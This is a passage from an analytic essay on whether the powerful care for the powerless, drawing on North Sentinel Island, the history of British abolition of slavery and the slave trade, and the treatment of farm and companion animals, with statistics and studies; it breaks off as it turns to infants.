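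India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island. Its inhabitants, perhaps 50 to 200 people, discourage visitors by shooting arrows at them, but they could not stop the Indian navy. India prosecuted none of them for killing an American missionary in 2018, and in March 2025 police arrested another American who had landed on the island and left a can of cola.

India gives up little by leaving North Sentinel alone, because the island has nothing the government needs. The Shompen, a few hundred forest people who mostly avoid outsiders, live on Great Nicobar, in the same island territory. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a new town on their island. Officials say they will protect the Shompen, but critics fear that disease and the loss of forest will destroy them.

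### Peace under a dominant power

Some people respond to these cases by arguing that large power gaps make the world less violent. Equals fight long and destructive wars because each side thinks it can win, while a much weaker side submits. The political scientist Stuart Bremer found in 1992 that wars between 1816 and 1965 were more likely to break out between states of similar strength. Those who make this argument also point to the period after 1990, when the United States had no rival and wars between states were rare. On this view, the dominant party's values matter more than the size of the gap.

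The objection is probably right about how often states fight, but a lack of battles does not mean the weak are doing well. In the valley example, the tribe would avoid a war by accepting 10 out of 100, and the Moriori did not fight a war either.

Battles between the US Army and Native Americans had nearly ended by 1890, but Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, mainly because the government divided reservations into private plots and opened the remaining land to settlers. Allen and Leonard (2021) argue that the government also used homesteading to make the loss of treaty land permanent, even where it lost the legal disputes. Battles were also few in the 1790s, but the tribes could still fight then and got much better terms.

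Being evenly matched before a war does not protect the losers afterwards. Around 1325, long before horses or guns reached the Great Plains, attackers killed at least 486 people at Crow Creek, a fortified village in what is now South Dakota. Benson attributes the attack to competition for farmland between two peoples who had fought over the region for generations. The two sides may have been evenly matched until the village's defences failed, but after that the villagers could not protect themselves. Few of the dead were young women, presumably because the attackers took young women captive.

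The claim about values also has some support. Germany surrendered unconditionally in 1945, and each of the victors had almost complete power over the people in its zone. The Soviet Union dismantled factories in the east and shipped them home. The United States gave West Germany more than a billion dollars in aid, although it had first told its commander to do nothing to restore the economy. By the time it sent most of the money, it wanted a prosperous ally against the Soviet Union, so the aid is only weak evidence that it cared about the Germans.

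## Enslaved people and the causes of abolition

Conquerors often put defeated people to work, as the Spanish did at Potosí. Slavery gave this power to private owners and made it permanent. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". By natal alienation he meant that slaves had no recognised claim on their parents, children or ancestors. A woman could not stop her owner from selling her son, who inherited only her status as a slave. Patterson called this social death, because slaves had no accepted place in society except through their masters.

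Social death left enslaved people without third-party protection, since relatives had no right to step in and courts seldom would. Jamaica's courts excluded slaves as witnesses, according to *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968), although slaves outnumbered the island's roughly 30,000 white people by ten to one. Planters' power came from guns, the militia and, if those failed, British troops, since they were physically no stronger than the people who cut their cane.

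Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and about 10.7 million landed. These estimates come from SlaveVoyages, a database of some 36,000 voyages. About 1.8 million people, or one in seven, never arrived, and most of them died at sea. The average ship took on 304 captives and landed 265. Many more people died during capture or on the way to the coast, but nobody has a reliable count.

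A captain could not sell a dead captive, so he had a financial reason to keep captives alive, but this did not always protect them. In 1781 the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw more than 130 living captives overboard. The ship's owners claimed insurance money for the people killed, saying the ship had been short of water. A jury found in the owners' favour, but the judges then allowed a new trial.

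### What owners' interest protected

An owner who can buy a replacement cheaply loses little money by working someone to death. Some Caribbean planters openly calculated that buying adults was cheaper than raising children. Ships landed about a million Africans in Jamaica, and traders resold some of them to other colonies, but only about 300,000 enslaved people lived in Jamaica in the early 1830s. Mainland North America received fewer than 400,000 Africans, but by 1860 the United States had nearly 4 million enslaved people, almost all of them born there.

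The price of replacements does not explain the whole difference. Cutting and boiling sugar cane was harder work than growing tobacco, and tropical diseases killed many new arrivals. The enslaved population of North America was already growing through births long before the United States banned the import of enslaved people in 1808.

Jamaica after 1807 is a better test, because Britain's ban on the slave trade cut off the supply of replacements while the climate and the crop stayed the same. Owners now needed births to maintain their workforce, but the enslaved population continued to shrink. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, which summarises research by the historian J. R. Ward, sets out two views of how owners responded. Some historians think that owners improved food and care to raise the birth rate. Others think that few managed any real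 improvement, because sugar prices were falling and emancipation seemed close. As in Thompson's account of impatient predators, an owner who expects to lose his slaves soon has less reason to invest in their health.

Where births replaced purchases as the source of enslaved labor, owners' financial interest protected enslaved people's health better than it protected their families. Owners had reason to feed children because healthy children were worth money, but they could also profit by selling them. Between 1790 and 1860, owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older American states to the cotton states further south and west, often after sales that separated parents from children.

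### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The British Parliament banned the country's slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Until the 1860s the navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships. If people did this for the sake of the enslaved, at a loss to themselves and without having to, it is one of the largest acts of care on record.

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery had helped to pay for British industry. He thought Britain turned against slavery once the sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. He called the abolitionist campaign one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time. In his account, British politicians claimed moral credit for ending a system that Britain no longer needed.

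The trade figures do not fit this account of 1807. Drescher (1977) argued in *Econocide* that Britain gave up slave trading because the public had mobilised against it, at a time when its slave system was close to its greatest potential value. According to The New York Review of Books, Drescher used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams. They show that West Indian trade with Britain grew sharply from the early 1780s to 1800, and that its share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) puts that peak at 21 percent, from 1803 to 1807. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806.

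Part of Williams's argument has survived. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (Ryden, 2001) uses Caribbean data to show that sugar planters were in an economic crisis in 1807, and argues that the crisis was critical to the timing of the ban. Overproduction can bankrupt planters even while their colony exports record amounts of sugar. Planters in that position would have found it harder to persuade Parliament that they urgently needed more workers. *Slavery and Anglo-American capitalism revisited* (Wright, 2020) also defends the claim that British industry no longer needed slavery by the nineteenth century.

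But a loss of interest in slavery would not explain why Britain paid to end it when it could have left the planters to fail. The colonies were in worse condition by 1833, but this was partly because of the ban on the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape found that British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the ban, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

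### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They counted eight kinds of loss and expressed each as a yearly average:

| Loss | Percentage of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
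| The slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

They give the total as 1.78, although the eight lines add up to 1.95. The difference equals the 0.17 for West African exports, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders.

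The government spent only 0.14 percent of national income, and most of that went to slave owners. The bulk of the estimate is business that Britain would have done had it kept trading and using slaves. This lost business is hard to measure because merchants who stopped carrying slaves could carry something else, and revolts might have ruined some of the plantations anyway. Counting only government spending and the higher price of sugar gives 0.38 percent, which is still more than the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

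Many supporters of abolition knew they would lose something by it. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. After Parliament rejected a ban in 1791, many families stopped eating sugar grown by enslaved people. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people took part. No enslaved person could have rewarded or punished any of them, and the boycotters could easily have eaten sugar at home without their neighbours finding out.

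### Why people campaigned

The campaign drew most of its support from Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they were mainly trying to reform England. The bishops and aristocrats who defended the planters also kept Dissenters out of the universities and many public offices. In the colonies, planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries. Many campaigners also believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning.

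Campaigners who expected God to punish Britain for slavery seem to have acted out of fear, with God as the third party who protects the slave. This fear differed from fear of a practical penalty because God would punish slavery only if it was wrong. Campaigners had to believe that Africans mattered to God before they could expect to suffer for Britain's treatment of them. Fear may explain their urgency, but their choice of cause still depended on a judgment about the slaves.

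The historian Christopher Leslie Brown examined the origins of the campaign against the slave trade in his book *Moral Capital* (2006). In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he explains that many people in the eighteenth century were horrified by what they heard about the trade but did nothing, so he tries to explain why some people acted. The American Revolution helped the campaign by making slavery a political issue, as each side used it to accuse the other of hypocrisy. Quakers gave up slaves partly to reinforce what set them apart from their neighbours. Clarkson, who was in his twenties when the campaign began, wanted to make a name for himself.

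Brown thinks that almost every abolitionist, with the possible exception of the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much. He doesn't think this made them insincere. Someone who enjoys being admired for helping enslaved people may still want to help them. But he adds that the campaigners took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves, and that most expected them to keep working much as before once they were free. Ridge's objection to Hume, that the strong may help the weak without respecting their wishes, applies to this kind of care.

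Few members of Parliament shared the campaigners' commitment. Kaufmann and Pape count about thirty reliable abolitionists in the House of Commons before 1807 and a similar number of reliable defenders of the West Indian planters, so the outcome depended on the other members. Many conservatives wanted to show that Parliament listened to the public, and giving up the slave trade was easier for them than letting more people vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, a share usually larger than the gap between the two main parties. Even ministers who cared nothing for Africans now had reason to fear abolitionist voters. In May 1833 campaigners delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of people who could vote.

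Industrialisation may have given these campaigners their influence. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) argue in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that it shifted power towards groups with different values and little economic interest in slavery. If so, enslaved people benefited from this shift in power without planters having to become kinder.

Historians disagree about how easily abolition could have gone another way. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure. Haiti is an obvious exception. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studies past campaigns for lessons about animal advocacy, thinks the British movement would probably have succeeded over a similar period even if West Indian slavery had seemed more valuable. Brown warns that nobody can know how events would have turned out.

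### The pressure of revolt

In August 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, burned plantations and killed many of their owners. French officials there declared slavery over in 1793. When Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control of the colony, the former slaves defeated it with the help of yellow fever, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. They won their freedom mainly by retaliating, as the equal-power hypothesis predicts.

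The effect on Britain is less clear. The revolt removed Britain's main competitor in sugar, which made British plantations more profitable. It also let abolitionists argue that every new shipload of captives made a British colony more dangerous. But in the 1790s the violence in France and its colonies made many British politicians afraid of any reform, and the bill to end the slave trade failed repeatedly.

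A revolt in Jamaica, led by the enslaved Baptist preacher Samuel Sharpe, had a more direct effect on abolition. It began after Christmas 1831. King's Collections' *Uprising in Jamaica* counts about 50,000 rebels, and Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion* more than 60,000. According to Making Freedom, about 900 enslaved people and 14 Europeans died, and the rebels damaged estates worth more than £1 million. Colonial authorities hanged Sharpe in May 1832. A week later, Parliament set up a committee to consider how to end slavery. Ward (2023) calls the revolt the immediate cause of the 1833 vote for abolition.

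Although the rebels could not defeat the British army, they could make slavery expensive. Leon-Ablan (2024) tried to measure whether this changed votes in an unfinished draft, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*. Many slave owners lived in Britain and had never seen their plantations. Leon-Ablan argues that when a revolt lowered the value of their slaves, these owners became more willing to accept compensation and pressed their local members of Parliament to support abolition.

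The final bill passed its second reading without a vote, so Leon-Ablan used seven earlier votes on its terms. He counted a constituency as supporting abolition if one of its members had sided with the abolitionists at least once. He compared 192 English and Welsh towns by how many residents owned slaves in colonies where there had been a large revolt since 1823. The more such owners a town had, the more likely it was to support abolition. By his calculation, the revolts account for the votes of 37 to 43 of the 192 towns. In Jamaica, he found that slave prices fell after a large revolt, while spending on soldiers and police rose.

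The result is suggestive but imprecise. The margin of error in Leon-Ablan's main estimate allows anything from about 5 votes to about 80. He also checked colonies without large revolts, where owners should have had no such reason to change their minds, and found no statistically clear effect. But his estimate for one of them, St Vincent, was about as large as the one for Jamaica, though less certain. The votes were about compensation and apprenticeship, on which owners and abolitionists often wanted opposite things, so a member who sided with the abolitionists was not obviously doing what a slave owner would have asked.

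Revolts also helped the cause of abolition by winning sympathy in Britain. After the Jamaican rising, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Baptist and Methodist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. These reprisals disgusted the British Dissenters who were about to gain the vote. History Today's *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’* notes that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, and his allies cited the revolts to justify their demands.

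Virginia and Jamaica both had revolts in 1831, but Virginia kept slavery. In August, Nat Turner and other enslaved people killed more than 50 white people in Virginia. The state legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it, and passed harsher laws against Black people, including a ban on preaching. Slave owners had far more power in Virginia's legislature than West Indian planters had in London, and Virginia had no mass movement against slavery. The Jamaican revolt helped to end slavery because people who did not own the rebels could decide how to respond.

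### What the freed people received

The act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people, which the American Historical Association's *New Histories of Atlantic Slavery and Emancipation* (2026) describes as the largest emancipation in the Atlantic world before the American Civil War. Parliament gave the slave owners £20 million, about 5 percent of Britain's yearly output, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Most abolitionist leaders objected to the payment because nobody could rightfully own a person. Upper-class members of Parliament did not want to weaken property rights, even over people.

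Freedom was also delayed by a system called apprenticeship, under which former slaves had to go on working for their former owners, at first without wages for most of the week. The government had wanted this to last twelve years, which, as Leon-Ablan points out, would in effect have made slaves buy their own freedom. Parliament chose a shorter period that would end by 1840. Campaigners then organised new petitions, and apprentices increasingly refused to work under compulsion. In March 1838 a motion to end the system at once won 215 votes out of 484, against the wishes of both party leaders, and the government gave in that summer.

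These terms suggest that Parliament considered the owners' losses more carefully than the slaves'. Compensation is still consistent with concern for the slaves, because the campaigners could not have passed the bill without it.

Forced labour survived in other forms. The act left out the territories of the East India Company, where the law recognised slavery until 1843. From the 1830s to 1917, ships carried more than a million people from India to plantations around the world on contracts that made it a crime to leave work. The navy rescued Africans from slave ships, but officials then bound many of them to employers as apprentices or enlisted them as soldiers. Murphy (2026) points out in *Experiencing Abolition at the Edges of Empire* that planters were extending slavery in newly conquered Trinidad and St Lucia while Parliament was restricting it.

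### How much of the credit belongs to care

Credit for abolition cannot be divided into percentages, because several of the causes may have been necessary. If the act of 1833 needed both the revolt and the campaign, the absence of either would have prevented it. But the mix of motives differed from one decision to another.

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 is weak evidence of what care can achieve on its own. Enslaved people had shown that they could destroy property, the owners received money, and ministers wanted votes. The act would probably not have passed when it did without people who cared about the enslaved, but these other factors helped a great deal.

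The 1807 ban on the slave trade is better evidence because the trade was still valuable to Britain, merchants received no compensation for losing it, and no revolt forced Parliament to act. The politicians who passed the ban had mixed motives, but they were responding to a public campaign whose supporters had little to gain. Fear of revolt and the planters' economic troubles made the decision easier, but they do not explain why hundreds of thousands of people had asked for the ban.

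The British patrols against the slave trade come closest to a pure case of unselfish help, because a captive on a Brazilian ship could not harm Britain and had nothing it needed. West Indian planters did want to cut off their competitors' supply of slaves, but they had little political influence by the late 1830s. Officials also came to think that national prestige was at stake. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that support for them was mainly ideological. Voters kept the government at this work for most of sixty years, and Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade.

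The British were willing to pay only so much to oppose slavery. From 1835 to 1846 import duties kept out cheap slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, at a cost to British consumers of at least £5 million a year. Abolitionists helped bring down a government that tried to remove this protection in 1841, but Parliament removed it in 1846. Plantations in Cuba and Brazil then expanded, and the number of captives leaving West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year. In 1850 Parliament voted to keep the naval patrols against slave ships, although British consumers were still buying slave-grown sugar.

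## Animals

Farm animals cannot resist as enslaved people could, by burning a plantation, stopping work or, like the former slave Olaudah Equiano, publishing an account of what owners had done to them. A bull may kill a farmer, but cattle on different farms cannot join forces, and no farmer treats his herd better because he expects a revolt. Animals cannot bargain, because they cannot make or understand an offer. They also cannot testify, so a court learns of cruelty only if a human saw it, filmed it or found the body.

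Animals are therefore the clearest case of a weaker party with no power, and Hume put them in the same position as his powerless creatures. Their owners have only other people to fear, if anyone. Owners need farm animals, but this gives them more reason to protect output than welfare. The villagers in Leeson's account could leave rubber in the forest until a trader offered cloth for it, but a hen cannot withhold her eggs. A chicken bred for meat reaches slaughter weight in about six weeks. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, found that more than a quarter of the British birds they examined near that age walked badly. Fast growth causes much of the lameness, but it also makes the flock more profitable.

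### How many animals people kill

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The total rose 1.85% in a year, while the human population grew 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks were second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The true total is higher because some countries do not report every species. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* adds that the count leaves out the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay eggs.

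Fish are harder to count because governments report them by weight. Mood and Brooke (2024) point out in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* that the FAO counts even wild-caught crocodiles individually, but not fish. To estimate the catch in numbers, they divided the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish. A tonne of 20-gram anchovies is 50,000 fish and a tonne of 25-gram anchovies is 40,000, so a small error in the weight greatly changes the total. Fishcount's similar estimates for farmed fish also have wide ranges.

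| Animals | Year | Number killed |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 2024 | 87.9 billion |
| Farmed fish | 2022 | 133 billion (86–181 billion) |
| Wild fish | 2019 | 980–1,900 billion |
| Farmed crustaceans, such as shrimp | 2022 | 630 billion (310–950 billion) |

The figure for wild fish omits illegal catches and fish that crews throw back dead, and the farm figures omit animals that die before harvest. Wild fish at least live freely until they are caught, but most crews kill them without stunning them first, so many suffocate.

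Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, estimate that 74% of the world's farmed land animals and nearly all farmed fish live in factory farms. They warn that the figure for land animals depends heavily on an older estimate whose method is unclear. "Factory farm" has no agreed definition. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains that American regulators define it by how many animals a farm confines and for how many days, not by how much room each animal has. By that standard, about 99% of American livestock lived in factory farms in 2022, including three quarters of the cows and more than 98% of the pigs and hens. The American estimate is much more reliable than the global one because it uses a national farm census.

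### Pigs, dogs and tree kangaroos

If people treated animals according to their mental capacities, pigs and dogs should fare about equally well. In *Thinking Pigs* (2015), a research review, Marino and Colvin concluded that pigs are cognitively complex and share many traits with animals that people consider intelligent, though they noted that scientists know relatively little about pig psychology. Dogs do not look cognitively exceptional compared with other carnivores and domestic animals. National Geographic's *Pet pigs can communicate with humans* (2019) describes an experiment in which untrained four-month-old piglets and puppies reacted to human cues in similar ways, though the piglets were less responsive.

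That difference may explain some of people's affection for dogs. Over thousands of years people bred dogs to work and live with them, and owners keep dogs partly for their attention. Owners may therefore treat dogs well partly out of need, and an animal that is less attentive has less to offer as a pet.

Some people buy a "mini-pig" as a pet without knowing that it will grow big, and most of these pigs end up in shelters or a vet puts them down. American shelters still kill about 600,000 dogs and cats a year, though they killed several times as many a few decades ago. Even an animal whose owner loves it deeply can be left with no protection if the owner changes his mind.

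Experiments suggest that classifying an animal as food is enough to lower people's concern for it. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals* (2011), Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian told people about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea that they were unlikely to have heard of. Those who learned that local people ate it thought it less capable of suffering and less deserving of moral concern. It made little difference whether people killed the animal or ate it after it died by accident. The participants had never eaten tree kangaroo, so they were not justifying having eaten it themselves, but they may have been applying a habit of thought learned from eating other animals.

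### Working horses after the tractor

American farms kept horses for their labour until tractors replaced them. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Cities changed even faster. Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business* estimates that the city had perhaps 100,000 horses in 1900 and fewer than 2,000 horse-drawn vehicles by 1940.

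Much of the early decline happened because farmers bred fewer horses. They bred about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918, and the average price of a horse fell from $97 to $63 in five years. Mohseni cites research showing that partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other, and that domestication gives one partner much control over the other's reproduction. That control meant people could get rid of most of their horses within a few decades by letting them grow old without breeding replacements. It is hard to call this cruelty, since a foal that nobody breeds does not suffer, and many working horses had led hard lives.

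Surplus horses that were still alive fared worse. Csorba's table implies that between 1948 and 1958 inspected slaughterhouses killed about 2.7 million horses and mules to make animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. He puts this at about 40% of the animals that disappeared from farms in those years, compared with 6% in 1940. That overstates the share of all the horses that died that went into pet food, because he counted only the yearly fall in the total, which leaves out old animals that foals had replaced.

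Horses later gained protection as companions. A 1966 law made pet-food companies list their ingredients, and The Chronicle of the Horse recounts that buyers were upset to find so much horse meat and that the companies switched to beef, so cattle were killed instead of horses. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007 after court rulings against them, but dealers kept sending horses to plants in Canada and Mexico. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Detailed Discussion of Horse Slaughter for Human Consumption* puts the number of American horses killed for human food at between 66,000 and 170,000 a year since 2000, out of a population of about 10 million.

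### Cruelty laws and their exemptions

Animals also have human defenders who gain little from protecting them. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle, horses or sheep cruelly. Two years later the abolitionist William Wilberforce helped found the society that became the RSPCA, which soon paid inspectors to look for offenders. Every American state now treats serious cruelty to animals as a felony, and courts send people to prison under these laws for cruelty to their own animals. These laws are evidence against Hume's prediction that the powerless will have only the kindness of the individuals who control them.

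But legislators protected animals mainly where doing so cost little money. Most American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer may legally confine a pig in a way that would be a crime if he did it to a dog. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food. Another federal law requires slaughterhouses to stun livestock before killing them, but the government does not apply it to poultry, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals Americans eat. Courts have also refused to give animals rights of their own. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled, by five votes to two, that an elephant called Happy could not use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, to leave the Bronx Zoo.

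Cage bans are stronger evidence of care than cruelty laws, because they restrict what farmers do for profit and raise the price of food. A typical American battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. The European Union banned such cages from 2012, but it allows larger ones with a perch and a nest. Since 2013 it has also limited how long farmers may keep pregnant sows in stalls too narrow to turn around in. Nearly 1.4 million people then signed a petition against all cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that date and later aimed for late 2026, so EU law still allows the larger cages in 2026. EU negotiators moved faster for pets, agreeing in November 2025 on the first EU-wide welfare standards for breeding and selling dogs and cats.

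The United States has no federal law on how much room a hen or a sow must have. About ten states have passed their own restrictions on cages for hens, and several of these laws also apply to food from out of state. California's Proposition 12, which 63% of voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. If the ban covered only California farms, farmers in other states could undercut Californians who gave their animals more room. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. In 2025 the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, and members of Congress introduced a bill to stop states from imposing such standards on livestock farmers in other states.

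### Votes won and lost

Voters have been willing to give farm animals more room at a modest cost, but not to close farms or slaughterhouses. In 2002, 55% of Florida voters approved a ban on narrow stalls for pregnant pigs, and in 2016, 78% of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens. But in 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, even though it gave farmers 25 years to adapt. In November 2024, about 64% of Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, and about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms.

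Many people who vote for cage bans buy eggs from caged hens. In *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California*, Lusk (2010) studied supermarket sales around the time of a 2008 vote to ban battery cages, which passed with 63.5% of the vote. News coverage of the campaign raised demand in the San Francisco area by about 180% for cage-free eggs and about 20% for organic eggs, but most shoppers there were unwilling to pay the extra price. Cage-free eggs had such a small market share at the start that they remained far behind ordinary eggs after demand nearly tripled.

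This gap could mean that voters are hypocrites, or that they did not realise a ban would raise prices. A more charitable explanation is that a ban frees far more hens than one household's purchases do, at the same cost to the household. Suppose a household eats 25 dozen eggs a year, about as many as one hen lays, and cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per dozen. Buying them costs an extra $25 and frees one hen from a cage. If a ban passes, the household pays the same $25, but 15 million hens leave their cages. Someone who would pay one cent to free a hen should therefore buy the cheap eggs and vote for the ban. The vote is evidence that people care about hens, though perhaps only enough to pay a cent for each one.

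### The price of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether people would let an animal die for money. Each participant at the University of Bonn could either take 10 euros and have the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or refuse the money and let the mouse live. About 46% took the money. The laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, so the experiment saved many of them.

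Other participants traded as buyers and sellers. The seller had a mouse, and the buyer had 20 euros to divide with the seller if they agreed on a price. If they made a deal, the mouse died, and either side could refuse. About 72% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, about 76% did. When people decided alone, the experimenters had to offer 47.50 euros before a similar share would let the mouse die.

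Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt with a partner, see others doing the same and concentrate on the bargaining. In the larger market, a seller could also think that somebody else would make the trade anyway. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later reproduced the original difference, but found that people who made the individual decision many times behaved much like the traders. Repetition may therefore explain the result better than markets do. The result is still relevant to food, because people who eat meat usually decide to do so again every day.

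More than half of those who decided alone gave up 10 euros to save a mouse that could do nothing for them. That is more generous than many people are to a human stranger in the dictator game, although the participants knew that experimenters were watching. It is also far more than most shoppers pay to improve the life of a chicken. The participants' only decision was whether the mouse would die, whereas nothing on a supermarket shelf makes a shopper think about one particular bird.

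### Species and mental capacity

Psychologists use the word speciesism for giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a questionnaire to measure it and found that people's scores were stable over time. People with higher scores also tended to show more racism, sexism and support for social hierarchy, so attitudes to animals seem connected to attitudes to weaker groups of humans.

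Across six studies with 2,217 participants, *Humans First* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that most participants put humans before animals even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Most people defend treating humans better by saying that humans have richer minds, and mental capacity did make some difference to participants' judgments. It mattered more when they compared animals with each other than when they compared humans. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola et al., 2021) found that people are readier to accept harming a few animals to save many than harming a few humans to save many. People thus often weigh harm to an animal against the benefits, while treating harm to a human as forbidden.

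In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 622 adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save in an emergency. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals. Some of the children may have understood death less well, but that does not explain why they valued dogs above pigs. They had already learned some of the distinction between pets and food.

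### What people spend on animals

Nobody tracks how much humanity spends to protect animals, but a rough estimate is possible. *Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) puts world spending on biodiversity conservation at $124–143 billion in 2019. If animal charities, shelters and the enforcement of welfare laws cost another $20 billion, which is only a guess, the total would be $144–163 billion. That is between 0.16% and 0.19% of world output that year, which was about $88 trillion.

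This estimate is probably too high, because much conservation money protects forests and rivers for people's benefit. If only a third of that money counts as spent for the animals, the share falls to about 0.07%. The estimate leaves out pet food and vets' bills, since owners get company in return. It also leaves out the higher price of cage-free eggs and whatever vegetarians give up. Including these would raise the figure, but a reasonable guess is still around 0.1%.

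Very little of that money reaches the animals that people harm most. Charities that campaign for farm animals spend perhaps $300 million a year worldwide, or about a seventh of a cent for each of the 221 billion land animals and farmed fish that people kill each year. People spend well over a trillion dollars a year on meat, fish, eggs and milk.

### How small concern permits great harm

The money people give to animals and the harm they do to them can come from the same level of concern. A person who cares slightly about an animal will still harm it if

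*b* > *w* × *h*

where *b* is what he gains from the harm, *h* is what he would pay to prevent it if he cared about the animal as much as about himself, and *w* is the weight from 0 to 1 that he actually gives the animal.

Suppose a person gives a chicken's welfare a weight *w* of 0.01 relative to his own, and that he would pay $100 to avoid living and dying as the chicken does. Sparing the chicken is then worth $1 to him. If a chicken dinner is worth $4 more to him than beans, he eats the chicken. If he eats 25 chickens in a year, he does $2,500 worth of harm for $100 worth of pleasure. But he gains nothing from kicking a chicken, so he wouldn't do it, and he would pay up to a dollar to stop somebody else. He can therefore support laws against animal cruelty and donate to a shelter without changing what he eats.

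If a chicken is worth $4 to someone who would pay only $1 to spare it, his concern will not protect it. Adding more chickens doesn't change this, because his gains grow with their number. The total harm depends on how much meat people want, and they want a lot. Small concern like this can save a species of frog if the cost is low, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used this kind of human kindness to argue about what AI might do for humans.

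If this account is right, animals should gain protection when harming them becomes less useful, even if people care no more than before. Whaling fits this prediction. Whalers killed huge numbers of whales while people needed the oil for lamps, soap and margarine, and most whaling countries had stopped by the time the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial hunting. Whales were also scarce by then, so profit had fallen for more than one reason. Britain banned fur farming in 2000, when only about a dozen farms were left. Poland is harder to explain this way because it had one of the world's largest fur industries when it passed a ban in 2025, though it gave farmers until the end of 2033 to close.

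South Korea's parliament voted 208 to 0 in January 2024 to ban the dog-meat trade from 2027. Farmers were still raising around half a million dogs for food, but few South Koreans ate dog and millions kept dogs as pets. The government promised to help the farmers move into other work.

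## Infants and parental care

Infants probably receive more care from the people who could most easily harm them than any other powerless group does. A newborn cannot hold up her head, run away, fight back or remember who hurt her, and she has nothing to trade. Yet most parents get up at night to feed her, carry her around for months and worry about her for years.

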